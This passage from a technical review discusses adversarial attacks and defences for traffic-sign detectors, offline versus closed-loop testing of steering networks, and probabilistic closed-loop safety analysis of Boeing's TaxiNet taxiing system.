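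| Share of frames in which the attack works | Real sign stays hidden | Car stores the false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically 0% | 18.2% |
| 10% | practically 0% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |
| 90% | 12.2% | practically 100% |
| 99% | 81.8% | practically 100% |

An attack's per-frame success rate in a component-level test can be a poor guide to how often it fools the car. A hiding attack that works in 90% of frames would make the car miss the sign in only about one approach in eight, while an appearing attack that works in 10% of frames would make it accept the false sign in seven approaches out of eight.

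The contrast is smaller in practice than in these numbers, because consecutive frames look alike and an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Hiding a sign for the whole approach is therefore easier, and a false sign is less likely to succeed in only an isolated frame. A hiding attack can also succeed without working in the last frames, because a car that first recognises a stop sign from two metres away cannot stop in time.

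The outdoor test by Wu and colleagues shows how success can depend on distance. Their detector had no memory, and the attack's success rate changed as the car approached:

| Distance to the stop sign | Frames in which the attack worked |
|---|---|
| 20 to 12 m | none |
| 12 to 8 m | 78% |
| 8 to 4 m | 100% |
| 4 to 1 m | 46% |

A car with spatial memorization would have stored the sign while still more than 12 metres away from it, so the failures at closer range would not have mattered. The 100% rate is correct for the detector at that closer range but is almost no evidence of how such a car would behave.

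Wang and colleagues included spatial memorization in new metrics for the success of attacks on the whole recognition system. In their analysis, hiding a sign is never easier than making a false one appear, and the two success rates can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more. They also found that the usual component-level score can differ from the system-level success rate by about 50 percentage points. The component-level score can be too high for hidden signs and too low for false ones, as the 20-frame example shows.

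Memory therefore protects against hiding attacks but makes false signs more effective. If the network reports a false sign in a single frame, a tracker without memory could filter it out when it disappears in the next, but a car that stores the sign can keep it in force until the car has passed. Engineers could make the car wait for a second recognition before it stores a sign. In the example, this would cut the success rate of a false sign that works in 10% of frames from 88% to 61%. But the success rate of a hiding attack that works in 90% of frames would rise from 12% to 39%, and the car would store genuine signs later. The right setting depends on whether a missed stop sign or a false one is more dangerous, which engineers cannot determine by testing the network.

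Spatial memorization makes it easier for false signs to fool a car, so it also cannot explain why they fail. Where an appearing attack failed on a commercial car, a more plausible reason is that it transferred poorly from the research detectors.

### Newer tests with false signs

Ma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the NDSS study, tested a newer "appearing" attack on two commercial cars from leading brands. They used a false 5 km/h speed limit sign and, on one car, a false "children crossing" sign, placed either in front of the car or to the side. They drove past ten times in each scenario while someone in the back seat watched the car's display. The display showed the false sign in 97% of the runs.

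Because of spatial memorization, a car might still have a sign stored from the previous run, so a single success could be counted several times. The team therefore drove each car away from the site after every run and made sure its memory was clear. The 97% result comes from only two cars, tested on a sunny afternoon. The test recorded only what the display showed and did not examine whether either car would have braked.

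The same study measured frame-level success outdoors, with a camera configured like those of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese automated-driving system. The false speed limit worked in at least 96.6% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues infer that a car with spatial memorization would accept the stop sign every time even then, but they did not test this on a car at night. If they are right, the frame-level score at night would understate the attack's success rate by about 52 percentage points.

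The team also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% thought the new false sign was real, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so many passers-by might find it odd.

In a closed-loop simulation, the new false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older attacks of the same type never did. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to range. The new sign worked from up to 30 metres away, but one of the older ones worked only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to react. The car may store a false sign after detecting it only briefly, but the detection has to come early enough to affect the driving.

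Other studies also describe attacks that fooled the network without changing how the car drove. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried patterns meant to make a network detect a stop sign. In several tests the network often detected one, but the car did not stop. The paper leaves the reason for future work. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks that cause more than 70% misdetection in the network can have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. The 2026 paper calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

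### Defences

Goodfellow and colleagues tried adversarial training on handwritten digits, and it is still among the strongest defences against attacks that resemble the training examples. Wu and colleagues compared it with several other defences, including their own, AdROD. They digitally inserted patterns meant to hide objects from the detector into pictures and counted how often the detector failed.

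| Defence | Stop sign | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 68.5% | 91.3% |
| Image compression (JPEG) | 75.1% | 67.4% | 89.5% |
| Finding and filling in suspicious patches | 72.8% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 19.0% | 67.6% | 61.4% |
| AdROD | 19.5% | 17.2% | 24.7% |

Adversarial training on stop signs gave almost no protection to pictures of people. Similarly, Alcorn and colleagues found that retraining a classifier on unusual poses helped little with new objects.

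AdROD uses random numbers to generate ten slightly different detectors for each frame and combines their results, so an attacker cannot know in advance which detectors to target. Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about the defence except these random numbers. These attackers had a highest success rate of 25.7% against stop signs, compared with 19.5% for an attacker who knew only the original detector.

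Running ten detectors on a computer meant for vehicles cut the frame rate from 66.9 to 5.4 per second. A second version of AdROD therefore runs one detector and adds others only when a sign it has been tracking suddenly disappears. It averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack. In the outdoor test, the attack worked in 2.5% of frames against the full version and 5.8% against the faster one. The rates were higher, between 22% and 35%, in recordings from another car with a wide-angle camera that made the sign look smaller.

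Wu and colleagues also tested AdROD in a closed-loop simulation. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time, at least two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it always stopped safely at speeds between 20 and 40 km/h. With the altered sign and no defence, results worsened quickly as speed increased. The full version of AdROD prevented all missed stops, while the faster version still allowed a rare miss at 40 km/h. Higher speed helps the attacker because the camera takes fewer pictures of the sign. At 20 frames per second, it takes 72 pictures over 20 metres at 20 km/h, but only 36 at 40 km/h.

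AdROD is designed for hidden objects and does not address false signs, so on a car with spatial memorization it targets the attack that is already harder to carry out.

Another approach compares the outputs of two networks that process the same scene. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached a printed, altered stop sign from 50 metres away. The object detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but a second network, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign. This disagreement raised an alarm. The attack targeted only the object detector, so this road test does not show how well the method would work against an attack on both networks.

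Physical tests of defences are often very small. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used a vision-language model to help train four sign classifiers. With printed patches on a real speed-limit sign, correct answers rose from 6 of 16 to 12 of 16. The longest test distance was 4.58 metres, which a car at 44 mph covers in less than a quarter of a second.

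The choice of metric also affects how good a defence looks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences against 13 attacks on pedestrian detection, using a new dataset of 94,000 images. It found that a defence's accuracy at locating patches is a poor guide to how well it protects the detector.

All these results depend on the attacks the researchers tried. A certified defence instead guarantees the network's answer against every attack within a stated limit. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, improved one such defence, PatchCleanser, for German traffic signs. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with square masks, one or two at a time, and classifies each masked version. Any small enough patch is completely hidden by at least one mask. If the classifier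 gives the right label under all 666 single masks and mask pairs, no patch of the stated size can change the final answer, regardless of its position or content.

With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the defence could guarantee the right answer for only 4.8% of test images. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues trained the network on masked signs, which raised the guaranteed share to 60.0%. Accuracy on unaltered images, with the defence running, fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

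The guarantee covers a single square patch covering up to 2.4% of the image. The sticker study used several stickers at once, and the patches in the small speed-limit test covered about 19% of the sign. Saxena and colleagues also used pictures that already showed mostly the sign, so Lu and colleagues' objection applies here too. A car's detector first has to find the sign, and the guarantee does not cover that step.

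On a car with spatial memorization, a guarantee for 60% of images could protect more than 60% of approaches to a real sign, because a few correct frames may be enough for the car to remember the sign. The increase depends on whether the unprotected images are spread across all signs or come mostly from the same ones, such as speed limits. The guarantee does not protect against objects that are not signs, because it only preserves the correct label of a real sign.

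## Steering networks tested on stored images and in simulated driving

The order of a network's errors matters for traffic signs because the car's software remembers earlier frames, and for steering because each command moves the car and so changes the next image. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how much this feedback changes test results. They tested the same networks offline on stored images, which is a component-level test, and online with each network steering a simulated car, which is a system-level test.

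### Three networks in 90 scenarios

Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda are convolutional networks from a public competition run by the education company Udacity. Each takes images from one forward camera and outputs a steering angle, with no separate planner. Chauffeur and Komanda also use information from earlier frames. The developers trained all three networks on 33,808 frames of real driving video. On a second video of 5,614 frames, the networks' average errors were between 0.9 and 1.4 degrees. Udacity's data do not state a unit for steering, so the conversion to degrees assumes that the largest value means 25 degrees.

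The team built 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. It chose the scenarios by pairwise testing, as the SMIRK team did, but varied 32 properties of the road, weather, traffic and surroundings. For the offline test, the simulator drove the car and recorded images with the correct steering angles. A network failed if its average error over a scenario was 2.5 degrees or more. For the online test, the network steered, and the team counted a safety violation if the car strayed about 1 metre or more from the centre of its lane.

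| Offline error | Violation online | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Small | Yes | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Large | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large | Yes | 36 | 15 | 23 |

Of the 76 large offline errors, 74 coincided with a violation online. In the two exceptions, the car was close to the limit when the road ended. But 150 of the 224 violations occurred without a large offline error. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, used two of the networks and 50 scenarios. Every large offline error there coincided with a violation, but 39 of the 87 violations occurred with only a small offline error.

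The baseline rate of violations was high, at 83% of all runs in the 90 scenarios. The rate was 77% in the runs that the networks had passed offline and 97% in those they had failed. Passing the offline test was therefore very weak evidence that the car would stay in its lane, and failing it was more informative.

Ul Haq and colleagues also tried to find when engineers could trust the offline result and skip the simulation. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours, and searched for rules based on properties such as road shape and weather. The best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time. On curved roads, the two tests disagreed about Autumn in 95% of cases.

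### How one degree becomes a metre

Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles drives along a straight road at 30 km/h, and the network always points the front wheels 1 degree too far left. The car then follows a circle with a radius of

2.7 / tan 1° ≈ 155 metres.

After d metres, the car is about d² / (2 × 155) metres to the left of where it should be. The assumed margin is 1 metre, the limit in the study.

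| Time | Distance travelled | Distance from the centre of the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one image) | 0.4 m | 0.6 mm |
| 0.5 s | 4.2 m | 6 cm |
| 1 s | 8.3 m | 22 cm |
| 2 s | 16.7 m | 90 cm |
| 2.6 s | 21.7 m | 1.5 m |

The car exceeds the margin after 2.1 seconds, or about 42 images. At 60 km/h it would take half as long. The offset grows with the square of the distance because the error keeps turning the car, which makes it move sideways faster. Offline, the network is wrong by 1 degree in every image, so its average error is 1 degree and it passes. In one of the study's own scenarios, the error was below 1 degree in every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

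The average error also ignores direction. A network that alternately steered 1 degree too far left and 1 degree too far right in successive images would get the same offline score as one that always steered 1 degree too far left, but after two seconds its car would be only a few centimetres off course.

The tests disagree partly because the offline limit is lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues set it at 2.5 degrees, the error they calculated would move a car 1 metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. This is correct for a car that travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course, but if the front wheels stay 2.5 degrees off, the car keeps turning and ends up about 4 metres to the side. A steady error would have to be below roughly 0.6 degrees to keep the car within 1 metre for that long, and all three networks averaged more than that even on the real video. The team reports that halving the limit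 changed the counts, but that the offline test still missed many violations.

The example also leaves out how the network responds to the drift it causes. Once the car is left of centre, the images change, and a good network steers back. Suppose it adds 2 degrees of correction for every metre off centre and straightens the car in time. The correction then cancels the 1-degree bias at half a metre, and the car stays in its lane. If another network adds only half a degree per metre, its correction doesn't cancel the same bias until the car is 2 metres off centre, which is too late to keep it in its lane. Images recorded from a well-driven car rarely show the road from off centre, so an offline test on them cannot distinguish the two networks.

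### A replication with a different result

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* and found that the two kinds of test mostly agree. They had two main objections to the original design. First, an average over a whole drive can hide large errors just before the car leaves the road. Second, the simulator's autopilot stayed in its lane, so its images and steering angles differed from those the network needed once the car had begun to drift.

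They trained Autumn and Chauffeur again for a small model car and for a simulated copy of it. Both cars drove at no more than 5 km/h on an 11-metre track that was 52 centimetres wide. The team caused failures by adding blur, fog and other distortions to the camera images. For each failure, they took the frames from the three seconds before the car left the track. They matched each frame to the most similar training image and used the human driver's steering angle for that image as the right answer. The offline limit was again an average error of 0.1 on the steering scale.

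| Car and network | Failures with a large offline error | Failure-free stretches with a large offline error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Autumn | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Simulated, Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Physical, Autumn | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Physical, Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

One row of the published table gives 16 failures for Chauffeur on the physical car, but the table's totals and the text both support 18.

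When Stocco and colleagues averaged over whole drives in the simulator, as the original study had, they missed 20 of 36 failures instead of 2. The choice of images and reference angles therefore explains much of the difference between the studies. But engineers can only pick out the last three seconds before a failure once they have seen it, so the method can help explain why a car left the road but cannot replace the drive that revealed the failure.

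The two results are compatible. In the one-degree example, the error looks small when it is measured against the correct angle for a car in the centre of its lane. Once the car is 90 centimetres to the left, it should steer firmly right, so a network that still steers slightly left makes a large error. The human drivers had recorded such recoveries for the training set, so Stocco and colleagues had reference angles for them. The failures in their study may also have been easier to catch, because a damaged image can cause a large error at once, without a slow drift.

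Results from the physical car weaken the other half of the original finding. In 9 of its 36 failure-free stretches, the car stayed on the track despite a large offline error. In one bend, the human steered about 10 degrees and Autumn about 16, and both got round safely. An offline test with one correct angle per image counts such a difference in style as an error. The 9 cases don't give a reliable false-alarm rate, though, because all the failure-free stretches for each network and car came from a single lap.

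### Simulated and physical cars

Results from an online test in a simulator may not carry over to a real car. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove the same kind of model car, at one-sixteenth scale, under 321 conditions with damaged or adversarial images. They used three networks in all and ran each condition for one lap in the simulator and one on the real track.

On undisturbed laps, the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the simulated and physical cars, but the distributions of the cars' positions on the track differed. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections, perhaps because real images are noisier and real wheels respond with a delay. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have made the simulator seem a faithful substitute for the physical car.

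The team scored each lap by whether the car left the track, how early, and whether it recovered. With damaged images, the simulated and physical cars scored the same in 58% of conditions, the physical car did worse in 27%, and the simulated car did worse in 15%. Adversarial images, by contrast, did more harm in the simulator in 16 of 36 conditions and did more harm on the real track in none.

For a safety claim, the important cases are those that pass in simulation and fail in reality. The physical car failed in 25 of the 86 conditions that the simulated car completed without leaving the track. The team could have found 21 of these failures by running the physical car in only the half of the conditions where the network had been least certain in simulation. They measured uncertainty by repeating the calculation with random parts of the network switched off and seeing how much the answers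 varied.

Simulators can also disagree with each other, as some of the SMIRK team found in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020). Stocco and colleagues tested at walking pace on one small track without traffic. Their results show that a careful digital copy can miss real failures, but the rates may not hold for a full-sized car.

### Do newer offline scores predict driving?

The three Udacity networks date from 2016, use one camera and control only the steering. Later work shows that the gap also appears in other networks. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) had already found that the squared error of a network's driving commands was very weakly correlated with how well it drove, and had proposed better offline scores. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested two of these scores on 82 variants of TransFuser,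 a larger network that also controls speed. Some variants used lidar as well as camera images. The variants drove 36 routes, averaging 1.5 kilometres each, in the open-source simulator CARLA.

The two older offline scores had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the offline score predicted the driving score perfectly. Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on images where the network was uncertain. That correlation accounts for only about half of the variation in the driving score (0.69² ≈ 0.48). On longer routes with a small real car, the unweighted error predicted the driving score better than the weighted error did.

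Offline scores predict simulated driving performance better when they take into account the consequences of a planned path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compiled published results for recent systems that turn sensor data into a path. The distance between the planned path and a human driver's path did not significantly predict how well a system drove in simulation. NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a four-second path for collisions, road departures and progress, ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as their simulated driving scores, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

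An offline score can predict the simulated driving score without predicting crashes, because the driving score mixes safety with progress. NAVSIM's collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score, and the best single predictor was how much progress the car made. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth of eight in simulated driving, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. NAVSIM also replays recorded traffic, which does not react to the car. *iPad* (2025) suggests that this is why better offline collision scores went with worse simulated driving across 20 saved versions of one driving system.

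### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

When a separate planner uses the perception network's output, engineers can ask which errors would change the plan. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe misdetections. Its score excludes hidden objects and objects that hardly affect the plan, and it treats overestimating an object's distance as riskier than underestimating it.

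*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes weighting each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision. The simplest measure of effort is the deceleration required to stop in time, v² / (2 × distance). At 44 mph, a car that first detects a pedestrian at 100 metres has to brake at 1.9 m/s². At 40 metres it needs 4.8 m/s², and at 20 metres 9.7 m/s², more than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed its car in Tempe.

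Such weights depend on the planner. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) identifies the parts of an image that matter to a planner by testing how the planner would react to hypothetical objects there. When the researchers applied the regions chosen for a controller that brakes on a straight path to one that follows a curved path, precision fell by 14 to 22 percentage points. A planning-aware score may therefore become invalid when the planner changes, even if the perception network stays the same.

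There is also little evidence that these scores predict driving performance better than simpler ones. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 object detectors in a complete driving system in CARLA. The general-purpose nuScenes Detection Score predicted driving performance better than average precision did, and the paper advised against relying only on planner-centred scores.

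### What an offline test can rule out

Offline testing is a good way to reject networks. If a network's steering angles are far from the reference angles on ordinary images, engineers have reason to stop before running simulations, provided they first check that the reference angles were the only safe ones. Offline tests can also rule out specific faults, such as a large error on a given set of foggy images. But a small average error doesn't rule out the car leaving its lane, because it doesn't show whether the errors are in the same direction or whether the network steers back after drifting.

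Engineers could close part of this gap by storing images of the road taken from chosen distances off centre and at chosen angles, and by recording the direction of each error as well as its size. To draw conclusions about the vehicle from those errors, they would still need a model of how it moves, such as the probabilistic closed-loop models that researchers built for TaxiNet.

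## TaxiNet: from a table of errors to the chance of leaving the taxiway

TaxiNet is a convolutional network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. From one camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used TaxiNet's error rates on stored images to calculate the chance that this loop ends in an unsafe state.

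Boeing specified two limits. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, because beyond that it leaves the taxiway. Its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline, because at larger angles it would be difficult to manoeuvre.

### From counts to probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues first divided TaxiNet's continuous outputs into classes. Position has five classes, each a strip 3.2 metres wide: one in the centre, an inner and an outer strip to its left, and the same to its right. A heading within about 11.7 degrees of the centreline counts as straight, and any other heading as left or right. The team then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted its answers. This is the confusion matrix for heading:

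| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right (1,972 images) | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

TaxiNet predicted the correct heading class for 70.0% of the images and the correct strip for 62.4%. It predicted "left" for 30% of the images in which the aircraft was heading straight, and it was much more accurate on left headings than on right ones. The team suspects that the camera's position caused this asymmetry.

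Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. If the true heading is straight, TaxiNet outputs "straight" with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. The team's model replaces the camera and the network with random draws using these probabilities, and it draws the estimated position in the same way from a second confusion matrix. To keep the model small, the team assumed that errors in position and heading are unrelated.

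Together with the controller and a model of the aircraft's movement, these draws form a Markov chain, a system that moves between a limited number of states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) had already described how to build such a chain from a confusion matrix and a controller. The chain's size depends on the number of classes, not the number of weights, so the method works just as well for a very large network.

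### Two steps by hand

The controller chooses one of three actions:

| Reported position | Reported heading left | Reported heading straight | Reported heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the centre strip | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre strip | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right of the centre strip | go straight | turn left | turn left |

Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre strip and is heading straight. TaxiNet then reports the centre strip with probability 0.842, a strip to the left with 0.010 and a strip to the right with 0.148. Multiplying these by the heading probabilities and adding up the combinations that lead to each action gives:

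- Go straight: 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.021 = 0.614
- Turn left: 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.021 = 0.121
- Turn right: 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.304 = 0.266

Going straight is the correct action, so the controller makes a wrong turn on more than a third of first steps. A single wrong turn is not yet unsafe. In the model, a right turn takes the aircraft into the inner right strip with its heading to the right. From there, a left turn straightens it, going straight takes it into the outer right strip, and another right turn takes it past the 35-degree limit.

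In this new state, TaxiNet reports the centre strip with probability 0.339 and a strip to the left with 0.001. It reports the heading as left with probability 0.107 and as straight with 0.377. The controller therefore turns right again with probability

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × 0.377 + 0.001 × 0.107 = 0.0368.

The chance of two right turns in a row is 0.266 × 0.0368 = 0.0098, or about 1%. Two left turns would also exceed the limit, but they add only about 0.000005, because TaxiNet never reported "right" for an aircraft heading left.

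Almost all of the two-step risk therefore comes from the 211 images in which TaxiNet mistook a right heading for a left one. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that TaxiNet makes no "blatant" errors about which side of the centreline the aircraft is on, and it confused the sides in only 8 images. But it confuses headings more often, and its overall accuracy does not show how much those errors add to the risk.

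Leaving the taxiway takes at least three steps. The most likely way is to turn right and then go straight twice, which has a probability of 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091. The chance of exceeding the heading limit within three steps is about 0.017.

For longer runs, the team used PRISM, a program that adds up the probabilities of all possible paths through a Markov chain. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to analyse the longest runs, which had a limit of 30 steps. The risk keeps rising with the number of steps, so a risk figure means little without that number. The model leaves out the aircraft's speed, so nobody can convert its steps into seconds or metres of taxiway.

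### A check that rejects doubtful images

The team also modelled a run-time check that looks for signs of error in the values of the network's internal units. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, a program searched for patterns of unit values that occurred only when TaxiNet's estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such pattern occurred in 755 images. During operation, the system discards an image and takes a new one whenever it detects one of the selected patterns. It aborts after rejecting ten images in a row.

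Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. On those, TaxiNet's accuracy was 76.0% for heading and 65.8% for position, compared with 70.0% and 62.4% on all images. The check was not very selective, since TaxiNet had the right heading class for 840 of the 1,983 rejected images.

The check improves safety more than the gain in accuracy suggests. With the published probabilities for images that passed the check, the chance of exceeding the heading limit on the second step falls from 0.0098 to 0.0043, mainly because TaxiNet mistakes a right heading for a left one in only 4.8% of these images, compared with 10.7% without the check. PRISM's results for longer runs also show lower risks with the check.

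### How certain are the probabilities?

The probabilities are estimates from a limited number of images. TaxiNet classified a right heading as left in 211 of 1,972 images, or 10.7%, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 9.3% to 12.1%. If this rate were the only source of uncertainty, the two-step risk would be between about 0.0085 and 0.011.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to account for the uncertainty in all the rates at once. FACT writes the risk as a formula in the unknown rates, then searches for the lowest and highest values that fit the counts. This takes far longer than PRISM's calculation. Within two hours, FACT could not get beyond a step limit of four, which allows only three movements of the aircraft because the model's step count starts at one. PRISM's results for longer runs therefore have no confidence intervals.

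Even for these short runs, the team had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never output "right" for the 2,101 images with a left heading, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.14%. In the one small case that FACT could calculate both with and without such errors, leaving them out made very little difference.

A potentially more important mistake is in the published FACT code for the model without the run-time check, which swaps two counts. It has TaxiNet placing a centred aircraft to the left 604 times and to the right 40 times, when the correct counts are 40 to the left and 604 to the right. The swap would raise the calculated two-step risk from 0.0098 to about 0.015. If the team ran the code as printed, its confidence intervals overstate the risk without the check, and therefore the benefit of adding it.

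### Bright and dark images

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split Boeing's images by lighting. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. The team, which included three members of the 2023 group, built a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition. This time they counted position and heading errors jointly, so they did not have to assume the two were independent.

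The aircraft taxied for two 20-step stretches, and the team calculated the chance that it would exceed either limit. For each starting condition, the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of matching the description in the table, and the team assumed the worst case for anything the description did not specify.

| Light in the two stretches | Start centred and straight | Start within 4.8 m of the centreline | Start in the outer right strip |
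|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The pooled row comes from a model that doesn't separate bright images from dark ones. In that model, the light is bright or dark at random at each step, in proportion to the number of images of each kind. From a centred start, the pooled risk is ten times the risk when the light stays bright and just over half the risk when it stays dark.

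The pooled figure is a reasonable average over many runs. If the split covered all the images, about 43% of them must have been bright for the two accuracies to average to the original 70.0%. Weighting 0.030 (bright) and 0.551 (dark) by the same shares gives about 0.33, close to the pooled 0.307. But nearly all of that risk falls on the dark runs, so an operator deciding whether to taxi tonight needs the figure for darkness.

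Darkness also changes the kind of error. For a centred aircraft heading straight, TaxiNet gave the right answer for 964 bright images and reported "centred, heading left" for 44. In dark images, it gave the right answer for 499 and made this error for 621. Each of these errors makes the controller turn right, so in the dark the wrong turns tend to go in the same direction.

Watson and colleagues also calculated limits on the risk when nobody knows how long the taxiing will last or how the light will change. They proved that if all stretches are bright and the aircraft starts in a good enough position, the risk over k stretches is at most 1 − 0.99^k, or 9.6% for ten stretches. If bright and dark stretches can come in any order, the limit is 1 − 0.694^k. This reaches 84% after five stretches, which is too loose to be a useful estimate of the true risk.

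The team advises taking its error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified. The difference between bright and dark is more trustworthy than any single figure. Even the lowest probability, 3% over 40 steps, would be far too high for routine use if it held for the real aircraft.

### When bad conditions persist

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images are representative, meaning independent samples from the mix of conditions the aircraft will encounter. The split by light shows how this assumption can fail even when the data contain the right proportion of dark images. Because darkness lasts for hours, a mix that is correct for a whole year of taxiing may be wrong for every run.

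Conditions missing from the data are a bigger problem. If the images include no fog, the confusion matrix contains no information about TaxiNet's errors in fog, so the error rates are unknown at every step an aircraft taxis through it. Confidence intervals do not help, because they measure only the uncertainty from having a limited number of images. Adding more images without fog would narrow the intervals, but the risk in fog would remain unknown. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) explicitly ties its model of the system to a particular environment, whose probabilities engineers have to infer from data.

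The Markov chain also assumes that errors are independent, because it makes a new random draw at every step. In the two-step calculation, the chance of a wrong right turn is 0.266 on the first step and 0.0368 on the second, and multiplying them is correct only if the errors are unrelated. But glare that causes an error in one image will probably still be there in the next. If every condition that causes the second error also causes the first, the two errors occur together with probability 0.0368, nearly four times the calculated risk, even though the confusion matrix is the same. Using separate models for bright and dark images removes only part of this problem, since each model still makes a new random draw at every step.

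The run-time check is even more sensitive to this assumption. If each image fails independently with probability 0.179, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 30 million. If a dirty lens causes the failures, all ten images will fail, and the chance of an abort could approach 17.9%. The model also keeps the aircraft in place while the system takes new images, but a real aircraft would keep rolling with no usable estimate of its position.

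Finally, the states are coarse. An aircraft that is 10 degrees off course counts as heading straight, and in the model it stays in the centre strip while the controller keeps going straight. At 5 metres per second, a real aircraft would drift sideways at 0.87 metres per second and leave the centre strip in less than two seconds. A lasting condition that shifts TaxiNet's estimate by a few degrees could cause such a drift without any error in the confusion matrix, because the reported class would still be correct. Small steering errors in the same direction had this effect on the simulated cars in the previous section.

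Error rates can also vary widely within a class. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, criticise the 2023 study for ignoring this. They modelled a car that brakes for an obstacle, with a simulated detector whose chance of detecting it falls from 82% at 20 metres to 62% at 30 metres. If one class covers this whole range, a confidence interval describes only the average, about 72%. With enough data, the interval becomes so narrow that it excludes the true values at both ends. Likewise, if an aircraft stays near the edge of a strip, the error rate could remain much higher than the strip's average.

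Cleaveland and colleagues therefore widen each interval by an estimate of how much the detection rate changes within the class. In their test with the simulated detector, the resulting range contained the car's true chance of stopping safely for every class width they tried. Without the widening, it did so only for very narrow classes. But narrower classes contain fewer images each, which makes their error rates more uncertain.

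Simulating complete taxi runs avoids the coarse states. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) did this with another version of TaxiNet, adding random noise to the camera images. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline and 10 degrees off course. After 381 runs, the team could not confirm at least a 90% chance that the aircraft would be within 1 metre of the centreline 100 metres later.

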